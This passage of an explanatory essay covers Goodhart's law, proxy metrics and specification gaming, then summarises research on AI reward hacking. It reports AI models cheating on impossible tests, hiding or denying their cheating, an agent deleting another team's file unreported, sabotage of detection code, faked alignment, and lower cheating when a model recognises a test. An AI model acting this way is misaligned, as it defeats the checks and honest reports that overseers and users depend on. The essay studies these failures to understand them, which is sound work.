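Outages make the news, but a patch that stops an attack usually leaves nothing to report, so the harm from not patching is clearest when an attack succeeds. In March 2017 Microsoft released a fix for a flaw in Windows. Two months later the WannaCry attack used that flaw to lock computers around the world, and disrupted at least 81 of the 236 health trusts in England. The UK's National Audit Office found that every infected health organisation had been running unpatched or unsupported versions of Windows. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance made a similar point to Forlini about the November outages, comparing them to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which disrupts traffic but is better than letting the bridge collapse.

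The share of outages that involve a safeguard is also a poor guide to whether safeguards help. Suppose a service would have 100 outages a year without safeguards and has 10 with them, 5 of which the safeguards cause. The safeguards would then cause half of all outages, even though they cut the total by 90%. Hochstein's conjecture could therefore be true of systems that safeguards have made much safer.

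To find a safeguard's net effect, investigators need to compare similar systems with and without it and count all the failures in each group. Aviation researchers do this for the equipment that warns pilots of an impending collision. They simulate many dangerous encounters between aircraft and calculate a risk ratio, which is the number of near-collisions with the equipment divided by the number without it. For example, if there are 100 near-collisions without the equipment and 15 with it, the ratio is 0.15. The researchers also separate the near-collisions that the equipment failed to prevent from those it caused. If there were 12 of the first kind and 3 of the second, the equipment prevented 88 near-collisions and caused 3. The method depends on how realistic the simulated encounters are. A simulation in which pilots always follow the equipment's instructions would miss the danger shown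 by the 2002 collision of two aircraft over Überlingen, Germany, which killed 71 people. One crew had followed a controller's instruction to descend while their warning equipment was instructing them to climb.

Companies could randomly assign similar servers to receive each patch either immediately or after two weeks of testing, then compare the harm from outages and break-ins. Many companies would have to take part, because serious break-ins are rare. An attack can also spread between servers in different groups, so it might be better to assign whole networks rather than individual servers. No such trial appears to exist for the patches of autumn 2026.

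A rough calculation shows which numbers matter most. In 2026, attackers are known to have exploited 1,363 of 100,000 publicly disclosed flaws, according to figures from the security firm VulnCheck in The Straits Times, or about 14 in every 1,000. Suppose a bank has 1,000 flaws to patch. An immediate patch has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an outage, and a tested one has a 1 in 10,000 chance. For each of the 14 exploited flaws, waiting two weeks gives attackers a 1% chance of breaking in:

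- Extra outages from patching immediately: 1,000 × (0.001 − 0.0001) = 0.9
- Break-ins avoided: 14 × 0.01 = 0.14

Patching everything immediately is then worthwhile only if a break-in costs the bank more than about six times as much as an outage (0.9 / 0.14 ≈ 6.4). The bank would do much better to hurry only the 14 patches that matter, but it can't be sure in advance which those are. The result depends heavily on the 1%, which is a guess. If attackers with AI tools raised it to 10%, patching immediately would avoid 1.4 break-ins and would be worthwhile even if a break-in cost somewhat less than an outage.

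## How proxy metrics come apart from goals

The bank with 1,000 flaws to patch wants to prevent break-ins, but break-ins are too rare to judge its security staff by. Suppose it judges them instead by the share of flaws they patch within a day. If attackers exploit only 14 of the flaws, the staff could report patching 98.6% while leaving all 14 open. This could happen without dishonesty if the 14 are in old systems that are hard to patch, because staff trying to raise their figure would naturally leave those until last.

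### Goodhart and Campbell

In the early 1970s, central banks began setting targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each country tended to choose whichever of several measures of the money supply had most reliably tracked national income. By 1975, many of these relationships had broken down. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, discussed Britain's troubles that year in *Problems of Monetary Management*, later reprinted as Goodhart (1984).

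In a later account, reposted online as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart recalls that the oil shock and a property crash could explain some of the breakdown. But he was struck that the relationships seemed to have failed worst for the measures that central banks had chosen as targets, so he proposed "Goodhart's Law" at a conference in Sydney. It states that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once people put pressure on it to control something. He meant this as a humorous aside and based it on limited observation. In 1997, Marilyn Strathern gave the law its more familiar wording, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

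The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion in the mid-1970s from studies of public programmes. He proposed two "pessimistic laws": the more people use a social statistic to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it is meant to monitor. Both happened with the pharmacy's "orders closed" target. When the assistant closed an unfilled order, the figure became less accurate and the customer became less likely to get the insulin.

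Campbell took his evidence seriously but admitted it was mostly anecdotal. In Texarkana, for example, contractors paid according to pupils' gains on a test taught them the answers to some of its questions. Some police forces were judged by the share of crimes they solved, and burglars could get lighter sentences by confessing to unsolved burglaries, probably including some they hadn't committed. The share of solved crimes went up, and the burglars who confessed to the most crimes got the best deals.

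### Four ways the link can break

Goodhart and Campbell described how proxy metrics diverge from goals but did not separate the causes. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four causes, which often occur together.

*Regressional* Goodhart happens because selecting for a high score also selects for luck. Suppose a company tests 50 AI models on a short exam and buys the one with the highest score. That model is probably good, but it probably also got questions that suited it, so it will tend to do worse at work than the company would expect from its score.

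In *extremal* Goodhart, the relationship between proxy and goal holds for ordinary cases but not for extreme ones. A video service might find that people who watch for 40 minutes enjoyed themselves more than people who watch for five. If it then selects the videos that play longest, it may end up with ones that people fall asleep to. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that this problem is harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart, because behaviour can change sharply as the optimiser gets stronger.

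A proxy can also correlate with a goal because a third factor contributes to both. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of long answers from an AI model, which may tend to be better because informative answers take more words. A developer who rewards length gets more words without more information. This is *causal* Goodhart, in which someone changes the proxy in a way that doesn't advance the goal.

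*Adversarial* Goodhart requires another party with goals of its own. If a software company pays programmers for each bug they fix, they can earn more by writing easy bugs and then fixing them. Manheim and Garrabrant relate this to the story, possibly a legend, that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones. The other party need not be malicious, as in the pharmacy example, where the assistant only wanted a respectable daily figure.

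Each cause needs a different fix. A longer exam would reduce the role of luck in choosing an AI model, but the video service could collect more data on people who watch for less than an hour and still learn little about what happens after eight hours.

### How much of a high score is luck

The regressional effect can be calculated exactly in a simple case. Suppose a candidate has a true value V and a test adds an error X, so the score is U = V + X. Assume that V and X are independent and that both follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, centred on zero. Their variances, which measure how widely they spread, are σ²V and σ²X. For a candidate who scored u, the probability of each possible true value v is proportional to

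exp(−v² / 2σ²V) × exp(−(u − v)² / 2σ²X).

The first factor is largest when v is zero, because most candidates are ordinary. The second is largest when v equals the score, because most errors are small. Their product is another bell curve, so its average is at its peak, where

v / σ²V = (u − v) / σ²X.

Solving for v gives the expected true value:

E[V | U = u] = u × σ²V / (σ²V + σ²X).

If the true value and the error have equal variances, a score of 3 predicts a true value of 1.5. If the error has four times the variance of the true value, the same score predicts only 3 × 1/5 = 0.6.

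A higher score on the same test still predicts a higher true value, so the company should buy the AI model with the highest score but expect its true value to be lower than that score. The correction can change the choice if some candidates took a more accurate test. A score of 2 on a test with a quarter of the error variance predicts a true value of 2 × 1/1.25 = 1.6, which is more than the 1.5 predicted by a score of 3 on the original test.

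This effect may explain part of what Goodhart saw. Central banks chose the measures with the best records, and some of those records were probably due partly to luck. The relationships would therefore have tended to weaken even if nobody had tried to control anything.

### Why heavy-tailed errors are worse

With normal errors, being more selective always helps, because very large errors are extremely rare. If huge errors are more common, being too selective can undo the benefit. Suppose a program grades answers whose true quality follows a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. It grades 999 out of 1,000 answers perfectly, but in the remaining case it malfunctions and adds 100 points, however good or bad the answer is. A user accepts only answers that score above some minimum:

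| Minimum score | Accepted answers that are malfunctions | Average true quality of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 1.5 |
| 2 | 4% | 2.3 |
| 3 | 43% | 1.9 |
| 4 | 97% | 0.1 |

Raising the minimum grade from 1 to 2 improves the accepted answers. At a minimum of 4, hardly any grade is high enough unless the grading malfunctions, so nearly all the answers the user accepts are there because of malfunctions and are about as good as answers chosen at random.

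In this example the error can't exceed 100. A heavy-tailed error has no such limit, and the probability of an error larger than x falls more slowly than any exponential function as x grows. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that under certain conditions, selection on such a score eventually achieves nothing. As the minimum score t rises, the average true value of whatever passes returns to the average of the whole population. They assume that:

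- the error X and the true value V are independent, and V has a finite average;
- X is "subexponential", which roughly means that when two errors add up to something huge, one of them is nearly always responsible for almost all of it;
- extreme true values are sufficiently rarer than extreme errors, so that for some p > 1, tᵖ × P(V > t) / P(X > t) approaches zero.

They also prove that selection can raise the average true value without bound if V is still independent of the error and has no upper limit, and if very large errors are rare enough that P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) approaches zero as t grows, as it does for normal errors. For some heavy-tailed errors, however, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that among the top scores, a higher score goes with a lower true value.

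To check whether real scores have heavy-tailed errors, Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which are AI models that score another model's answers during training. The scores looked mostly light-tailed. But they don't expect the errors to be independent of true value, and without independence, even light-tailed errors don't guarantee that the candidates with the highest scores have high true value. In one of their examples, the test is perfectly accurate except for candidates whose true value is between −1 and 1, who get large, normally distributed errors. Excellent candidates are so rare that the very highest scores go almost entirely to mediocre candidates whose errors raised their scores.

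### When the proxy leaves something out

Random error is often easier to deal with than omission, since repeated measurements can average out the error. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study what happens when a proxy leaves out part of the goal. Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, meaningful engagement, diverse content and the well-being of the community. Well-being and diversity are hard to measure, so the designers tell the system to maximise only revenue and engagement.

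The system has limited space on the page and limited attention from its users. At first it may raise revenue by using space that was doing little good. Once no slack is left, it can raise revenue only by taking resources from something else, and taking them from diversity or well-being doesn't lower its score. If the system settles on a final arrangement, diversity and well-being must both be at their lowest possible levels. Otherwise it could reduce one of them further, use the freed resources to earn more revenue, and get a higher score.

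This doesn't yet show that the result is bad, because the revenue might be worth it. The main theorem gives conditions under which it isn't:

- Every attribute is good, and having more of it uses more resources.
- The proxy rewards each attribute it includes, omits at least one, and never changes.
- The optimiser continues until the proxy is as high as it can go, or keeps rising if there is no maximum.
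- For any level of overall value, going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than that level. Mathematicians call the corresponding condition compactness.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

Under these conditions, the true value eventually falls below any given level if the omitted attribute's lower limit is low enough for that level.

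The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives an example with two attributes that is small enough to calculate. Let x be happiness, which the optimiser can measure, and y be beauty, which it can't. Overall value is x + y, and resources limit the choices to those where 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Starting from x = 3 and y = 3, the overall value is 6. The optimiser then maximises x alone, which pushes y down to its lower limit. In Neth's example that limit is 0, but the result changes greatly if it is lower:

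| Lowest possible beauty | Happiness reached | Overall value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 |
| −100 | 4.32 | −95.68 |

Between the first and last rows, the optimiser trades 100 units of beauty for about 0.07 units of happiness because beauty has no weight in its score.

The theorem therefore connects gaps in a domain model to the failure of proxies. A program can calculate a proxy only from what its domain model records. An omission may do little harm while people use the program to look things up, but once they optimise the proxy, they move resources from whatever the model omits to whatever it includes. The pharmacy's staff have limited time, so if they get credit for closing orders but not for phoning other branches to find insulin, cutting those calls is an obvious way to save time.

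Neth objects that the compactness condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it doesn't guarantee harm unless the lower limit is low enough. In the example with a limit of 0, a world that starts at x = 2 and y = 2 has a value of 4, so the optimiser improves it slightly, to 4.25. The condition is too strong because it excludes any situation with a limit to how bad things can get, and proxies can clearly fail there too.

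Neth suggests a condition that is easier to apply. Fully optimising a proxy ends up worse than doing nothing if the proxy omits some attribute, and reducing that attribute to its minimum would make things worse than they are now, whatever else improved. Having medicine in stock is probably such an attribute for a pharmacy, since no number of closed orders would make up for empty shelves.

Both versions describe the end result of optimisation but not how long it takes to reach, so a real organisation may stop optimising well before the harm begins. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) also suspect that a model realistic enough to show what extreme optimisation would do in the real world might be too complicated to analyse.

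### Health spending as a stand-in for need

A well-known 2019 study in *Science* by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues measured the harm caused by a proxy in American healthcare. It examined a commercial program that hospitals used to choose patients for extra help, such as additional nursing and appointments. The program was supposed to find the patients with the greatest need for care. It used each patient's predicted cost as a proxy for need, since sicker people generally cost more and hospitals have good records of costs.

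The program did not use race as an input, and it predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. But Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had less access to care. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a White patient to get the same score. Black patients made up 17.7% of those whose scores were high enough for automatic referral. The researchers simulated a correction by replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally sick at the cutoff. This raised the Black share to 46.5%.

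In the regression example, the errors were centred on zero, so they favoured nobody. Here, costs were systematically lower relative to need for one group. Comparing the predictions with actual costs would not have revealed this, and more cost data would only have helped the program predict the wrong thing more accurately. To find the problem, the researchers needed a separate measure of health. They used the number of active chronic illnesses, which is also a proxy. If people with poor access to care are also less likely to be diagnosed, the real gap was larger.

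Obermeyer and colleagues then worked with the program's maker and found that predicting a combination of health and cost reduced the measured bias by 84%. In October 2019, New York regulators asked UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary Optum made the program, to show that the program was not discriminatory or stop using it. A federal rule issued in 2024 required healthcare organisations that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify and reduce discrimination from tools that support decisions about patients. The same proxy could still cause bias in other programs, because spending is easier to find in hospital records than need.

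### Benchmarks

Benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI models, are proxies for how useful and reliable a model will be in practice. Scores usually come from one attempt at each question, so a model that scores 97% may be less consistent than readers expect. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models from leading providers on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They grouped the questions into families of four close variants to check whether a model was right consistently.

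The best five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and closely related questions. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time ranged from about 8 to 80 percentage points. Problems with visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

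Arithmetic explains part of this gap. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets four answers in a row right with probability 0.97⁴, or about 89%. This is close to the measured 86%, so for the best models the two figures may mostly reflect the same small error rate. The better proxy depends on the work. A user who checks every answer may care most about the 97%, but an agent that has to take 40 steps without a mistake has only about a 30% chance of success at the same error rate.

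Humanity's First Exam is also an imperfect proxy. Kelly and colleagues selected questions on which failure by a leading model would be surprising, so the scores don't measure how often models fail at ordinary work. They published only about a fifth of the questions and kept the rest for private testing. This should make it harder for developers to train models on the answers, the way the contractors in Texarkana trained their pupils.

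### Why people use proxies anyway

Decision-makers can't avoid the problem by using the true goal instead, because a complete description of what people value would be too complicated to write down, and parts of it may be impossible to measure. As Neth points out, this creates a dilemma for anyone who wants to apply decision theory to a real problem, since any utility function simple enough to use is so simple that it can fail.

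A crude measure may still be better than none. Even with the noisy test, whose error had four times the variance of the true value, the company could choose a candidate with an expected value of 0.6, compared with 0 for a random choice. Despite his pessimistic laws, Campbell wanted governments to measure the effects of their programmes much more often. He thought achievement tests could be valuable indicators under normal teaching, but lost their value when the scores became the goal of teaching.

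Neth proposes measuring the loss from optimising a proxy against either the best possible outcome or doing nothing. In the example of happiness and beauty, the best possible value is about 6.64 and optimising the proxy leads to 4.25, a loss of about 2.4. It would therefore be worth giving up as much as 2.4 in value to find and pursue the true goal. If doing so would require a greater sacrifice, optimising the proxy is still slightly better than doing nothing when the world starts at a value of 4, but much worse when it starts at 6.

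The same reasoning applies to the pharmacy. If the staff at a branch had neglected half its orders, judging them by "orders closed" would probably get more customers their medicine at first. Once the staff had filled every order they could, only orders like the one for insulin would be left, and the easiest way to improve the figure would be to close them without filling them.

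## How the same gaps lead to specification gaming

Closing unfilled orders is specification gaming, because it meets head office's target as written without achieving what head office intended. When an AI model games a specification to earn a reward or a score, researchers usually call it reward hacking. AI models often learn it through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and comes to repeat the actions that earned the most.

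*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a collection of about 60 examples. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to put a red block on top of a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm turned the red block upside down instead. In another, an AI model steering a boat in a racing game earned points for hitting targets along the course, so it went round in circles hitting the same targets and never finished the race.

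Many of the older examples come from digital evolution, in which a program scores a population of designs, copies the best ones with small random changes, and repeats. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) contains 32 anecdotes selected from 90 submissions. In one, Karl Sims, a computer graphics researcher, evolved virtual creatures to swim. His simulator calculated their motion in steps, each slightly inaccurate. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts so quickly that the inaccuracies added up to extra speed.

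People contributed these cases because they were surprising, so the collections show how varied specification gaming is but not how common it is. Krakovna and colleagues argue that the underlying problem in such cases is a false assumption in the design of the task, rather than the bug itself. The assumption is often about a detail the designer never considered, just as the designers at Thule never considered the moon.

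### When a proxy can be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of the true goal. This is a very demanding condition. A proxy can rank every outcome correctly and still fail it, as in this invented scoring of pharmacy orders:

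| What happens to an order | Value to the customer | Score for the staff |
|---|---|---|
| Staff fill it the same day | 10 | 10 |
| Staff fill it the next day | 8 | 4 |
| Staff never fill it | 0 | 0 |

If the staff fill every order the next day, the average score is 4 and the average value is 8. If they fill half the orders the same day and never fill the rest, the score rises to 5 but the value falls to 5. The score undervalues next-day orders, so it becomes hackable once the staff can mix outcomes. Skalse and colleagues prove that this is the usual case. If an AI model can mix its actions in any proportions, and the proxy and the goal rank two mixtures differently, the proxy is hackable unless the proxy or the goal gives every mixture the same value.

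But a hackable proxy may do no harm. Staff who pushed this score as high as possible would fill every order the same day, which is also best for customers. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition that allows for this. It compares the optimised behaviour with a base policy, such as how the staff worked before head office introduced the score, and assumes that the score tracked the goal under that policy. Optimising the score is reward hacking if the result is worse than under the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this definition less strict than the earlier one. Under this definition, optimising the score in the table is not reward hacking, but optimising "orders closed" still is if the staff used to fill most orders and now close them unfilled.

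### Accident and search

An ordinary failure occurs when circumstances happen to expose a gap between specification and intention. At Dhahran, for example, a small arithmetic error accumulated because the Patriot battery happened to run for 100 hours. In specification gaming, an optimiser is rewarded for finding such a gap. Small errors accumulated in Sims's simulator because the program kept copying the creatures that gained most from them.

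The pharmacy's gaps could cause either kind of failure. Suppose head office puts an AI agent in charge of stock and rewards it for each day the records show at least ten boxes of insulin. Leaving crushed boxes listed as "in stock" and lending boxes through shelf 99 would both protect its score. The staff's two habits combined by chance to cause a shortage one Monday, but the agent would have a reason to combine them every day.

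To see how quickly a search can find a gap, suppose that one try in 1,000 falls into it. The probability that n independent tries hit it at least once is

1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| Independent tries | Chance of finding the gap |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

A team that runs 100 tests will therefore probably miss the gap, while an AI model that makes 5,000 attempts in training will almost certainly find it.

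Training then makes the exploit more common. In a simple model, each round of training multiplies a strategy's frequency by its average reward. Suppose the exploit always earns 1, while honest work earns 0.5 on average because half the attempts fail. The odds of the exploit against honest work double every round. They start at 1 to 999, reach about even after 10 rounds, and are over 1,000 to 1 after 20. By contrast, if one customer order in 1,000 falls into a gap by accident, that rate will stay about the same after years of use.

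The search also favours gaps that nobody notices, so specification gaming tends to produce silent failures. Training discourages any exploit that lowers the score, and the exploits that survive are those scored as successes.

Real searches use earlier results and other information to choose what to try next. They may never find an exploit that needs several steps if the first step earns no reward. But an AI model that can read the scoring code doesn't have to find an exploit by chance. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on one set of tasks and more than 43 times as often on another. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) suggests this may be because o3 could see the entire scoring function in the second set, though those tasks may also have been harder.

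### What each mechanism contributes

Complexity adds gaps. If a system has ten gaps that a search hits independently at the same rate, 500 tries are enough for a 99% chance of finding at least one.

There is some evidence that AI models cheat more in complicated settings. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. For example, a test might expect 3 when the instructions imply 2. The researchers told the models to follow the instructions, so any model that passed must have cheated. With a single expected answer changed, GPT-5 cheated on 2.9% of small, self-contained tasks but on 76% of tasks from large software projects. Complexity may not explain the whole difference, because the models also had more tools in the larger projects.

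Simplifying a specification leaves some of the designer's intentions unstated. Smith's factoring program returned 1 × 14 because its author forgot to rule it out. A stronger optimiser finds more such omissions. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a poor algorithm may miss a loophole and do roughly what its designer wanted, while a very good one may find an intricate solution that nobody wanted. A specification can therefore work for years, then fail when someone installs a better AI model.

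Overloaded reviewers let exploits through. Zhong and colleagues had AI monitors read the cheating attempts, and the monitors caught 86% to 89% on the simpler tasks but only 42% to 65% on the complex ones. In the earlier example, 5,000 tries have a 99% chance of producing at least one exploit. If a monitor has an independent 89% chance of catching each exploit, the chance that at least one gets past it is 42%. If it has a 65% chance of catching each one, that rises to 83%. Training would then reinforce the exploits the monitor missed.

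A proxy objective can reward an agent for exploiting the gap between the proxy and the real goal. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test by Gray Swan, an AI safety company, in which an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. Free space was easy to measure, but the objective omitted the other team's needs, and an optimiser tends to sacrifice what its objective omits.

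### How an accepted cheat spreads

A measure can lead agents to cheat even without further training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on problems from ImpossibleBench. Every agent had instructions not to bypass the tests or write code aimed at particular test inputs, and it could stop and explain why if the task was impossible. Working alone, 7% of agents based on the model GPT-5.6 Luna cheated.

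Vaid then put the agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code. The record automatically labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests, including the faulty one. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The teammate's example explains only part of the rise from 7% to 94%. The team instructions also said that code passing the visible tests is accepted, and this sentence alone had a large effect. When Vaid gave it to agents working by themselves, 30 of 68 cheated. The comparison between 94% and 4% is also imperfect, because some problems may be easier to cheat on, which would make both the first cheat and later ones more likely. Vaid avoided this problem in a later experiment by controlling what was in the record. The share of agents that cheated was 44% when the record contained no accepted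 cheats and 96% when it contained one.

Rejecting cheats did not fully prevent later ones. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw one of these cheats in the record still cheated. Vaid suggests that an "accepted" label may act as permission, but that agents can also see a method that works in the record, even after a reviewer has rejected it. Since every correct program failed the faulty test, the cheat was the only example of code that passed.

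An honest agent's warning in the team chat worked best when it came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat was unlabelled in the record, but 82% did if the cheat had already been accepted.

It is less clear how far the habit extends to other tasks. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread from neighbour to neighbour on the first problem, but none of the 3,055 agents that worked on the second problem cheated.

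The effect also depends on the AI model. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and used only programming problems with one faulty test, so the results don't show how often such cascades start in ordinary work.

Similar cascades can start without a planted cheat. The technology site tbreak describes an experiment in which 100 AI agents worked on mathematical proofs and shared what they learned. After they had solved 37 problems properly, one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. The exploit spread through the shared library, and the agents used it to pass the remaining 34 problems in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents objected by warning others, checking the false proofs or filing complaints, but they could not stop it.

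### When the AI model knows what the user wants

The comparison with accidents fails in one important respect, because a modern language model can often identify the purpose of its task, while the boat in the racing game and Sims's creatures could not. METR let o3 produce a plan that exploited the scoring system, then asked it whether the plan matched the user's intention. In all ten attempts, o3 answered "no".

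Stating the intention had almost no effect on o3's cheating in one task METR tested, though it should have helped if the cheating came from an unstated intention. METR added instructions such as telling o3 not to cheat or to solve the problem in the intended way, and o3 still planned to cheat in most runs. Even when the task was presented as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs, though METR thinks o3 could probably tell that this story was contrived.

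Zhong and colleagues got better results by changing the prompt's wording. On one set of impossible tasks, a stricter prompt with instructions to stop and explain any flawed tests cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1% and o3's from over 85% to 33%. This prompt gave the models an alternative to cheating, whereas METR's instructions to o3 were mainly about what to avoid. In another experiment, on larger projects, an option to hand the task back to a person cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1. So a poor specification, especially one that leaves no acceptable way to fail, explains some of the cheating but not all of it.

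One possibility is that training teaches a model to pursue whatever its grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), using versions of o3 saved at different stages of training, before any safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained both on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader prefers a certain style of code and that another party, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. If the first copy uses the style 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap of 50 percentage points measures how much the model favors the grader's preference over the other party's.

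This gap grew during training, while the gaps between other parties stayed small. Late in training, the model's honesty also depended much more on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The trend comes from a single training run, and the released o3 had further training. Still, it suggests that what a model has learned about people's wishes may have little effect on its behaviour if it has also learned that someone else determines its reward.

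Asking a model whether it cheated may also become less useful. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked.

### What else AI models learn from cheating

In November 2025, Anthropic researchers led by Monte MacDiarmid published a study of how learning to cheat affects an AI model's other behavior. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's real training that they knew were exploitable. The model learned to cheat, as expected, and at the same point in training it began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users and pretending to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked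 it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of runs.

When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared. This suggests that the wider misconduct arose because the model was generalising from behaviour it classed as forbidden. A creature that evolved to twitch has no concept of forbidden behaviour, so it could not have generalised in this way.

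InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) briefly mentions a larger experiment, which Anthropic reported in August 2026. Anthropic trained a model on 80 exploitable environments. In simulated security exercises, the trained model attacked outside systems to steal an answer key, which the version before this training never did. The trained model appeared well behaved in tests without a clear grader. The researchers concluded that reward hacking in training may have contributed to recent security incidents, which would help explain why Mythos 5 pursued its tasks so strongly.

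### Low scores on recent tests

Some newer models cheat much less on standard tests. In December 2026, Gray Swan published results from 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with each variant repeated five times. According to Faisal, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. InternetUA reports 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9% for Grok 4.7. Because the rates differ so much between models released around the same time, reward hacking does not seem to be an unavoidable result of making models more capable.

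A model's low score on a test for cheating may partly reflect its ability to recognise the test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment that added one line to a task, saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely changed (57% to 53%). The author calls this work tentative, and the result comes from one artificial task. But if Fable 5.2 sometimes recognises a test without being told, its measured cheating rate will be lower than its rate in ordinary use.

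The measured cheating rate also depends heavily on the test. Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's 84 cases and cheated 4.1% of the time in Gray Swan's testing, but it cheated about 30% of the time on a benchmark that peralice was still developing. The cheating rate is itself a proxy, so a developer who trains models to lower it on known tests may not reduce cheating elsewhere.

### Would a perfect objective be enough?

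Suppose that someone wrote a reward with no gaps at all. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that the trained model would still fall short of it. They call the contrary belief, that training produces a model which satisfies its objective, the "objective satisfaction assumption". They reject it using a standard result from machine learning, which divides a model's shortfall into three parts:

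total shortfall = approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error.

Suppose the pharmacy chain trains an AI model to predict which medicines will run out, and its objective is simply to be wrong as rarely as possible. In this invented example, the best conceivable predictor is wrong 1% of the time:

- The best predictor that this type of model can represent is wrong 2% of the time, so the approximation error is 1 percentage point.
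- The chain has only a few years of sales data. The predictor that fits those data best is wrong 5% of the time on new cases, which adds 3 points of estimation error.
- Training stops before it finds that predictor and produces one that is wrong 6% of the time, which adds 1 point of optimisation error.

The total shortfall is 5 points, even though the objective was exactly what the chain wanted. Maier and colleagues consider estimation error the most serious of these because it changes what the model in effect learns. If insulin ran out only in winter during those years, the model may learn to rely on the season instead of the wholesaler's warnings, and its training will not reveal the mistake.

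This part of the argument is sound, but it establishes only that some error remains. A predictor that is wrong 6% of the time may still be very useful. Maier and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that continued optimisation is liable to end in people losing control of AI systems. For this they rely on mathematical results like those on heavy-tailed errors, in which too much optimisation can do harm. They acknowledge that mathematicians have proved these results only for particular families of distributions. They think the harmful case is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because a complicated goal leaves many ways for the error to grow. Nobody has yet tested this judgement by measuring the errors in AI systems, and they argue that nobody can, since the true goal has no formula.

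They recommend limiting optimisation, for example by stopping training early or restricting model size. But they also argue that nobody can locate in advance the point at which optimisation becomes harmful. If so, nobody can know whether a particular limit is low enough or gives up useful improvements for no gain in safety.

### Finding gaps before they do harm

Developers can also find gaps during training by watching what the optimiser exploits. Lehman and colleagues call one category of their anecdotes "unintended debugging", because evolved programs exposed faults the researchers didn't know about. Sims repaired his simulator after seeing how the creatures moved, and later creatures had to swim properly.

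Accidents seldom expose a gap this early. Knight Capital's leftover code went unnoticed for nine years before it caused a disaster. If an AI agent had made 5,000 attempts during a trial to keep the pharmacy's records above ten boxes, head office would probably have learned about shelf 99 before any customer went without insulin.

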